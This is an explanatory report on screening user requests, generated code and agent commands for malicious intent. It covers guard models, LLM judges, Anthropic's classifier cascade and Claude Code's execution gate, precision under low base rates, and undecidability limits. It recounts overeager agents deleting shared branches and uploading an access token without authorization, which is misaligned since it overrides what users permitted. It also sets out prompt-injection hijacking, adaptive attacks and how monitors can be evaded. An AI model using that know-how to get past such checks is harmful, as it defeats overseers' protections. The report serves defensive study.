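# Screening user instructions and generated code for malicious intent with a large language model

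## What is screened, at which point, and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write text, including working computer code. The same model can write a payroll script or ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore place checks around the models they offer to programmers, and some of these checks are themselves language models. In this report, a screen is any model or program that reads a user's request, the code a model wrote in reply, or the command a model is about to run, and decides whether to allow it, block it or pass it on for review.

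Programmers use these models either as coding assistants, which return code as text and leave the programmer to decide whether to run it, or as coding agents, which also run the code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of the ways coding agents damage the projects they work on, describes how tools that began as code generators now navigate repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and its history), change files and issue shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines an agent system as at least one generative model together with software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. It adds that such systems can work with little or no human oversight. A screen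 may therefore be the only check on an agent's code before it runs.

### From request to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to compress every log file older than thirty days in a project and report how much space this saves. The agent lists the files, writes a short script, runs it and reports the space saved. Screening can happen at three points in this process.

An instruction screen checks the request before any code exists, so a block leaves nothing to undo. But the one-sentence request doesn't specify whether the script will delete the original files before checking the compressed copies.

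A code screen checks the script after the model has written it and before anyone accepts or runs it. The deletion step is now visible, but the context needed to judge it may not be. For example, emptying a folder is routine if it holds temporary files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of the customer records.

An execution gate judges each command or tool call just before it runs. A tool call is an agent's request to use an outside function, such as a web search or a file edit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate like this in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For the log files, such a gate might judge the listing and the running of the script separately. It can work from the actual command and target, but a block this late may leave a job half done.

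One product can have screens at several of these points. Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall has one component for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its own rules), one that audits an agent's written reasoning, and one for insecure code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes a monitor that covers prompts, tool calls and outputs. Adding screens also increases false alarms. The log-file request is harmless and should pass every screen, but if three independent screens each block 1% of harmless items by mistake, at least one of them will block about 3% of harmless requests.

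### Three sources of harm

When an agent is about to delete a database, the right response depends on where the idea came from.

The malicious intent may come from the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) treats requests for malware as a separate risk, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse them. Refusal fits here because the person asking wants the harm. A provider may also want to look at the rest of the account.

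A malicious instruction may come from an outsider rather than the user. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a file, web page or tool result that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI calls the result agent hijacking and lists emails, websites and code repositories as routes. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a taxonomy of agent risks, adds tool descriptions and requests into which a user has unknowingly pasted a bug report containing a planted instruction. The user has done nothing wrong, so the right verdict is to ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task. Refusing the user would let the attacker stop the task.

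An agent can also go too far on its own. *SNARE* (2026) calls an agent overeager when it receives a benign prompt and completes the task, but also performs actions that nobody authorized. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In these cases, the gate should block only the unauthorized action, without refusing the user's request, and let the agent find another way or ask.

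OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) already used this division for an agent that browsed the web, where the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned". Anthropic further divides the cases where the agent is at fault into overeagerness, honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also points out that blocking the action is the right defence whatever the cause. That is true at the moment of execution, but the cause still determines what should happen next and what a screen needs to read. To judge the user's request, a screen needs a policy on what users may ask for. To detect an injection, it needs to know which text came from the user and which from elsewhere. To judge overreach, it needs a record of what the user allowed. A good score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of performance on the others.

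### Malicious code, insecure code and code that could be either

Malicious code is meant to cause harm, whereas insecure code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, usually because its author was careless. A common example of insecure code is a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. Insecure code should be repaired, while malicious code should be refused. Screening for them also takes different tools. LlamaFirewall checks for insecure code with a static analysis engine, a program that examines code without running it. Malicious code may contain no programming errors, so a tool that is good at finding errors can still miss it.

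The two categories overlap, because an attacker's whole aim can be to introduce a flaw. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), planted bug reports led a repair agent to reintroduce vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed.

Requests need a similar distinction, between asking for ransomware and asking how it spreads. Collections of test prompts have not always separated the two. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) merges several such collections and labels 1,554 prompts according to whether they seek executable malicious code or security knowledge. A screen that blocks both kinds would score very well on a test that counted every prompt as malicious, but it would also block questions from people studying for a security exam.

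Dual-use code is harder to screen because the same program serves both legitimate and malicious purposes. A port scanner tries a machine's numbered network ports and lists those that respond. An administrator runs it to find services left running by mistake, and an intruder runs it to find a way in. Reading the code more closely will not distinguish the two uses. A remote administration tool, which lets one person operate another's computer from a distance, is standard at company help desks, but it becomes a remote access trojan when used without the owner's knowledge. Code that hides the program from the computer's owner may be a clue, since a help desk has little reason to include it, but most of the functions are common to both.

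Anthropic and OpenAI classify activities somewhat differently. Anthropic, describing the safety classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5, counts scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk dual use, remote access trojans as prohibited malware, and general IT and network administration as benign. OpenAI counts large-scale scanning as high-risk dual use. For the high-risk activities on its list, such as developing exploits, Anthropic says legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorization. Neither appears in the code, and the request contains only what the user chooses to claim about them.

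Anthropic has moved part of that question out of the screen by verifying users. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, organisations that prove their identity and line of work can get help with penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The safeguards may block the same request from an unverified user. Requests with stated malicious intent are forbidden at every level of access. The correct verdict on a text can therefore depend on the account that sent it, so anyone labelling a test set without account information has to make an assumption about the sender.

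### Measuring a screen

Measures of how well a screen detects malicious requests start from a count of four outcomes. If 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, a screen that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will catch 95 malicious requests, miss 5, block 999 harmless ones and allow 98,901.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
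| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the screen catches, here 95 of 100. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share that it misses, so the two sum to one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the screen blocks, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are malicious, here 95 of 1,094, or 8.7%.

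People tend to expect a much higher figure. A screen that errs on only one harmless request in a hundred sounds as if its alarms should nearly always be right, yet more than ten of its alarms are false for every one that is true. The reason is the base rate, the share of malicious items in the traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, gives the general formula. With π for the base rate, it comes to:

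precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The same screen would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half malicious. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) does this calculation for real detectors of prompt injection. The better detector's implied precision falls from 0.893 when one item in ten is an injection to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) finds the same steep drop with an LLM judge, a general language model that receives written criteria and returns a verdict. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.117 against ordinary harmless cases and 0.039 against difficult ones.

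If the screen in the table had perfect recall and caught all 100 malicious requests, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 48.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which makes similar calculations for defences against impersonation, suggests raising precision by checking only at the points where a decision matters most, since attacks make up a larger share of the cases there. It also recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known.

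A rate of 8.7% may be tolerable if a block only makes the agent try another command, but not if it suspends a paying customer's account. OpenAI accepted lower precision for its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor in exchange for higher recall, but the same system card lists limited precision among the remaining risks because many false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Anthropic made a similar choice with its "safety margin", a band of mostly innocent requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

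Published rates also need a unit, such as per request or per command. A 1% false-positive rate per request is a mild annoyance. At 1% per command, an agent that issues a hundred harmless commands has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent.

All of this assumes that someone knows which items are malicious. OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they use the same definitions. In *PreAct-Bench*, human annotators who gave ratings from 0 to 5 reached an average agreement coefficient of 0.469, where 1 would mean full agreement. A difference of a point or two between screens means little if the people who labeled the items disagreed that much.

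### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and adaptive defences

A fixed test uses items chosen in advance and not adjusted to the screen. It is repeatable and allows a fair comparison between two screens. An adaptive test lets the attacker adjust to the screen. Real attackers can do that, so a low miss rate on a fixed test is evidence about known attacks but much weaker evidence about new ones.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an idea of how large the difference can be. The agency tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks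 also worked in simulated settings they had not been designed for. Repeated attempts raised the success rate too. In a separate comparison of five harmful tasks, the average rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. The model is old, and these figures measure the agent's own resistance with no separate screen in front of it, so they don't indicate the miss rate of any current product. They do show that the 11% rate depended as much on the old attacks as on the model.

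An adaptive defence is a screen that its makers set up or retune in response to a known attack. OpenAI does something similar with the model itself, rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra to make sure that they no longer work. The company can also make that model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, the test examples included successful jailbreaks that a previous version had missed. This maintenance is sensible, but the term "adaptive defence" could suggest that the screen has passed an adaptive test. A retuned screen that catches the known attack has passed a fixed test, and its performance on an adaptive test is unknown until somebody attacks the new version.

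## How the published screens are built

An LLM judge is the easiest screen to update after a new attack, because its rules are plain text. Other designs take more work to build, but developers choose them because they are cheaper to run, faster or harder to manipulate.

### Prompted judges

An LLM judge reads the written criteria, the item to judge, and instructions for formatting the answer. The criteria for a code screen might block programs that encrypt people's files without their consent but allow backup tools that encrypt files for their owner. *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guide from LM Studio, which makes software for running language models on personal computers, includes a template for such criteria. The template defines key terms, then lists what violates the policy (label 1) and what does not (label 0). The second list can name harmless programs that resemble harmful ones.

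The judge can return only a verdict or write out its reasoning first. Returning only a verdict is faster and cheaper, because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing time. It also makes scoring possible. The model assigns a probability to each candidate token before choosing one, so if the answer must begin with "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" shows how close the decision was. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's guard models, describes using this probability as a score with a threshold. The screen allows a request that scores 0.3 if the threshold is 0.5, but blocks it if the threshold is 0.2. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but causes more false alarms, and a developer can adjust it without changing the criteria.

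Written reasoning gives a reviewer something to check when a user disputes a block, but it doesn't reliably make the verdict more accurate. The software company ServiceNow built its guard model AprielGuard to run with or without reasoning, and Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in *AprielGuard*. On public tests of harmful content, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. On 282 long documents that the team assembled, reasoning cut recall for harmful content from 0.96 to 0.78 and lowered the false-positive rate only from 0.01 to 0.00.

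Reasoning makes more sense where false alarms are the main problem. The execution gate in Claude Code gives a quick verdict first and reasons only about the actions it would block. If the verdict follows a paragraph of reasoning, it is no longer in the first token, but a developer can still word the prompt to make the screen block more or less readily. Anthropic instructs the quick stage to "err on the side of blocking".

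### Guard models

A judge built on a large general model takes a lot of compute to run on every request. A guard model is usually smaller, and its developers train it only for screening.

Meta released an early screen, Llama Guard, in December 2023. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) took opening prompts from an Anthropic collection and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks the company's models to find faults, then labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs to fine-tune a small Llama 2 model, that is, to train it further on examples of the new task.

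Llama Guard takes a list of categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI agent, so one model can screen both requests and replies. To train it to follow the list instead of memorising the categories, the team deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A developer can then supply a different list at run time, with or without a few examples, and the model will try to apply it. A developer screening code would have needed to supply one, because none of the six original categories mentioned malicious code. The closest was "Criminal Planning", with arson, kidnapping and theft as examples.

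Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a later version, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs on a single graphics processor. Its default list of categories puts malware under non-violent crimes, alongside fraud and burglary. A request for ransomware to use on somebody else's computer would fall under this category. A separate category, "Code Interpreter Abuse", covers attempts to attack the machine that runs a model's code, for example by breaking out of the sealed environment the code runs in. Under Meta's instructions, the prompt for checking a request must leave out the reply, while the prompt for checking a reply must include the request as context.

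The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Where an example had no label, the team assigned one by a vote among several Qwen models. Qwen3Guard returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for items on which reasonable policies differ. To find such items, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient version of the model and labeled as controversial the examples on which the two disagreed. The user chooses whether to treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

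The choice of mode changes the scores a lot, and the better mode varies by test. On ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Nvidia's Aegis test, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test, but nobody can know in advance which mode will be better for live traffic. A second variant, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks each token of a reply as the main model writes it, so a provider can stop a harmful answer partway through. The team reports that this is modestly less accurate than checking the finished text.

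AprielGuard returns two verdicts, one on whether the content is harmful and one on whether somebody is trying to manipulate the model. The training instructions that Kasundra and colleagues used classify a blunt request for something harmful as unsafe but not adversarial, because the user hides nothing. When a conversation ends with the assistant's reply, the harm verdict covers only that reply. If a user bluntly asked for malware and the assistant refused, AprielGuard should therefore label the conversation safe and non-adversarial. This is fine for blocking harmful output, but a provider that wants to find malicious users would have to run the check on the request before the assistant answers.

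OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that use no fixed list. They take a policy and an item together and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas an ordinary classifier must be retrained because it infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples and isn't given the policy. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents one implementation, which uses the policy as the model's standing instructions and requires the reply to end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

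These models are similar to a prompted judge, but their special training seems to help. In an internal OpenAI test, each model received several policies at once and got credit only if its verdict was right under all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking on this test, though OpenAI implies that gpt-5-thinking, a general model, is much larger. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking was slightly better.

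This flexibility can mean higher computing needs, slower checks and lower accuracy. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists one H100, a high-end data-centre chip, as its hardware requirement. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, so a developer can trade some thoroughness for speed. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool for its own products, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. To save time, OpenAI sometimes runs that tool on content the user has begun to see.

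| Guard model | Fixed categories | Where malicious code falls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 6 | No category |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Malware named under non-violent crimes; separate category for abuse of code interpreters |
| Qwen3Guard | 9, one of them for requests only | Hacking named under non-violent illegal acts; malware not named |
| AprielGuard | 16 | Malware named under "Security Threats", with terrorism and weapons |
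| gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Wherever the developer's policy puts it |

None of the five has a category for malicious code alone. Even where a list names malware, a developer can infer little about how much malicious code the model saw in training. Kasundra and colleagues generated their training text in formats such as questions, emails, short stories and forum posts. They don't list source code as a format, although their agent examples do include tool calls and code execution. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says that the company added no cybersecurity data when it fine-tuned those models, so their knowledge of malware comes from the general model they were built on. Such guard models are probably better at recognising requests for malware than the malware itself.

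OpenAI uses separate monitors for its own coding models, such as the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that these monitors may interfere with legitimate security work.

### A cascade: Constitutional Classifiers++

Most traffic is harmless, so running a full classifier on all of it wastes money. In a cascade, a cheap first screen checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive second one. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026. The name refers to a written "constitution" of rules that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

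Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found harmful exchanges that got through because neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

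To reduce compute, the team put a model about a third as large in front. It reads all exchanges and passes on about 10% of them. Because a flag from this model triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the team could make it oversensitive without annoying users. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it read every exchange.

In the final version, a linear probe takes its place. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing each token. The probe reuses these numbers instead of reading the text afresh. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

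p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant, while σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't cause a whole reply to be flagged. They also gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm. Without this weighting, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on harmless opening sentences, because a harmful and a harmless reply may begin with the same sentences, but the label covers the whole exchange.

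A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. In the team's example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model through an interface can't add one by itself.

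When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the purpose classifies the exchange. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's score (0.45). Including the probe's score improves the result because the two make somewhat different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

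Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows.

| System | Compute overhead, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

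The overhead figures are percentages of the computing used by the last-generation classifiers, not by the protected model. Anthropic had earlier reported that its first classifiers added 23% to the computing needed. If the last-generation system added about the same amount, the production system would add less than 1%.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The paper mainly compares this rate with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems just before it.

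The vulnerability rates are based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic's testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They found 13 such attacks on the last-generation system in 695,000 queries, 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000, 5 on the two-stage cascade in 569,000 and 1 on the production system in 198,000. At the cascade's rate, one would expect between one and two in 198,000 queries, so the production system's single failure doesn't show that it is any safer than the cascade. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems improve on the last generation. Together, the three had 8 failures in about 993,000 queries, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the old rate, although the bounties and some of the questions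 changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty program also got past the two-stage cascade consistently, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

The constitution, the test questions and the attacks all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so none of the rates in the table measures the screening of malicious code. The cascade and the probe should carry over to code with a new constitution and new training data, but the low refusal rate may not. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to a nerve agent, whereas programmers routinely ask for port scanners, encryption and remote administration. There is a small sign of this problem in the paper, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

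### An execution gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before most commands and file changes, and people who face many such questions stop reading them. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the mode as a "middle path" between constant questions and no checks. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

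As Anthropic described the design at launch, each action falls into one of three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's settings always allow. Claude Code runs these immediately, but it suspends very broad permissions, such as one that covers every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which also run immediately because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine, is in the third tier and goes to the gate. In the log-file task from the previous section, listing the files and writing the script would normally pass without a check, and only running the script would reach the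 gate.

The gate is an LLM judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It has two stages, both using the same model. The first stage answers whether to block the action with a single token, yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second stage reconsiders the action with written reasoning. Both stages receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all the computation from the first stage's reading of the prompt. In Anthropic's own test, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

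The prompt tells the model to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model must consider the contents of the script, not just the short command that starts it. The model first checks the action against the block rules. At launch there were more than twenty, including rules against destroying or leaking data, switching off logging, running code from unknown sources and bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. Finally, it considers what the user authorised.

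Anthropic's current configuration guide divides the block rules into two kinds. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says, and the built-in one concerns sending data out. Soft blocks don't apply when a listed exception covers the action or the user's message directly and specifically describes it. For example, "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The rules are written in ordinary prose, and an organisation can add its own, along with a description of the servers and repositories it trusts.

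When the gate blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. A wrong block therefore usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. Each check also delays the command, and on some accounts the customer pays for the tokens. Anthropic has begun moving the check to the server, which runs it while handling the session's ordinary requests. Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict.

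The gate checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, not whether the user is malicious. Anthropic tuned it for overeager agents and honest mistakes, where the user is the person to protect. An explicit request from the user therefore counts in an action's favour and lifts most blocks. The default rules also allow the agent to write security-related code as part of its task, and most edits inside the project never reach the gate. If a user asked for ransomware and the agent wrote it into the project folder, the code would probably not reach the gate until somebody tried to run it. Preventing that depends on the model's own refusals and on screens that check requests and code for malicious intent.

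### Context and manipulation

The gate receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it may contain a persuasive justification for the action, such as a claim that the user has already approved it. Anthropic also removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send a password file to an outside address, the gate receives the agent's attempt to send the file but not the page. That attempt is enough to block because the user never mentioned the address.

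Anthropic also tried showing the gate the agent's messages and the tool results, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the gate. Showing the gate only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the gate then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In Constitutional Classifiers++, the classifier improved when it was given more text, which seems to point the other way, but the added text had a different role. The exchange classifier needs the prompt to interpret the reply, and nothing in the prompt can authorise an answer about nerve agents. The gate in Claude Code has to determine what the user permitted, so any text that could be mistaken for permission is a risk unless it comes from the user.

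Because of this choice, the gate can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a computing job by a number the user never mentioned, it may have looked the number up correctly or made it up, and the search result that would show which is in the text that Anthropic removed. Similarly, if the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable and the gate can't see the variable's value, the current rules require the gate to block the command. The agent then has to repeat it with the full folder name written out. The gate also can't use a command's output to confirm that a repository is public, so the user may need to say so.

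Removing tool results from the gate's input protects only the gate, because the agent must still read them. A separate probe therefore scans each result for planted instructions before the agent sees it and adds a warning if something looks suspicious. To succeed, an injection has to evade the probe, mislead the agent and lead to an action that the gate classifies as what the user wanted.

Delegation between agents also makes screening harder. When one agent gives a task to another, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so a gate that watched only the second agent would treat everything in the instruction as authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the user's original words are still available for comparison, and checks the second agent's work when it reports back.

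Anthropic has since given the gate some context back. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the gate. This is fairly safe because the information comes from the program, not the agent. The gate also now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. That helps when a user has written "never force push" there, but the file often sits in the project's repository, where other people may be able to edit it. For this reason, Anthropic does not let settings files in the repository define exceptions to the gate, since a downloaded project could then bring its own permissions.

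## What theory says a screen cannot decide

Anthropic instructs the gate in Claude Code to judge what a command would really do. Computer scientists proved long before language models existed that, for some programs, nobody can work this out in advance. Newer results concern screens with less computing power than the model they guard. A third difficulty is that the text a screen reads may not contain the fact that decides the case, and more computing power would not supply it.

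### Why no detector is right about every program

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) defines a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs. Its short argument about viruses starts by supposing that a perfect detector exists.

1. The detector can examine any program and always answers correctly, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. A program can run other programs, so it can run the detector on its own code.
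3. Somebody can therefore write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of the answer. It spreads if the answer is "not a virus" and does nothing if the answer is "virus".

Suppose a program runs a malware detector on itself, then does harm only if the detector labels it safe. Either label is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. This holds however the detector works, so it applies to an LLM judge as much as to an antivirus scanner. Adding randomness to the judge doesn't help either. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if no algorithm can decide what a policy forbids, every randomised screen is wrong at least half the time on some output.

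Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the point from viruses to program behaviour in general. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can sort every program correctly into the two groups. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a screen can check whether a script contains the word "delete", but no screen can determine for every script whether it will ever delete anything. Rice's original theorem covered the results that programs return. A program can wipe a disk without returning a result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions a program performs.

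Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that involves no trickery. A program checks the even numbers from four upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program could reveal a violation but could never show that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that, for such prohibitions generally, watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can certify every safe program.

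### How far undecidability reaches in practice

Rice's theorem rules out an analysis that reaches the right verdict on every program. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from it, that nobody can govern an agent that writes in a general-purpose programming language by analysing its programs. That follows only if governing means reaching the right verdict every time. As Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the proof needs just one program that defeats the detector, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could even avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by allowing everything.

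Amer and colleagues consider a model that could produce any finite text and a policy that no algorithm can decide. They show that any screen that blocks everything forbidden must then also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Those outputs may still be rare in actual traffic. They also show that, for any fixed pattern of traffic and any error rate above zero, some screen blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs at less than that rate. The proof doesn't provide a general method for building such a screen.

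To measure how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs whose correct label Pérez-Acle couldn't establish, and random instructions are a poor model of the code people write. Still, the results suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone deliberately creates them.

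Attackers do set out to create them, so a low average error is limited comfort. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the screen, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the screen handles everyone else. The formula holds for any policy, decidable or not, but σ has to be measured because it can't be derived from a theorem.

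Real computers also have finite memory, and providers limit how long a program may run. These limits make the question decidable in principle, but answering it can take far too long. Evans's example of a very simple machine, a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2^131,072 possible memory states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Pérez-Acle proves that when programs have a time limit, a checker that is always right must spend about the whole limit on some of them, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find that deciding whether an agent is safe under finite limits is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.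 A quick code screen must therefore either make some errors or decline to judge some programs.

### From programs to conversations

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They assume that models read and write programs, and that providers want to allow programs that behave in some ways and forbid programs that behave in others. Under these assumptions, no screen on requests or replies can classify every program correctly. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when texts and memory are finite.

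Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument for finite outputs. They assume that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible form, that the recipient may know how to reverse it, and that a disguised forbidden text is still forbidden. A screen that reads only the output, without knowing what the recipient can decode, must then allow everything or block everything. Amer and colleagues find that a perfect screen always exists for outputs of limited length. The two results are compatible because Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas in Glukhov and colleagues' argument the status of a text depends on who receives it.

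The assumption about what the screen reads is the easiest to avoid. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, reads each reply together with the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their second result doesn't cover such a screen, though undecidability still applies to the screen.

### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

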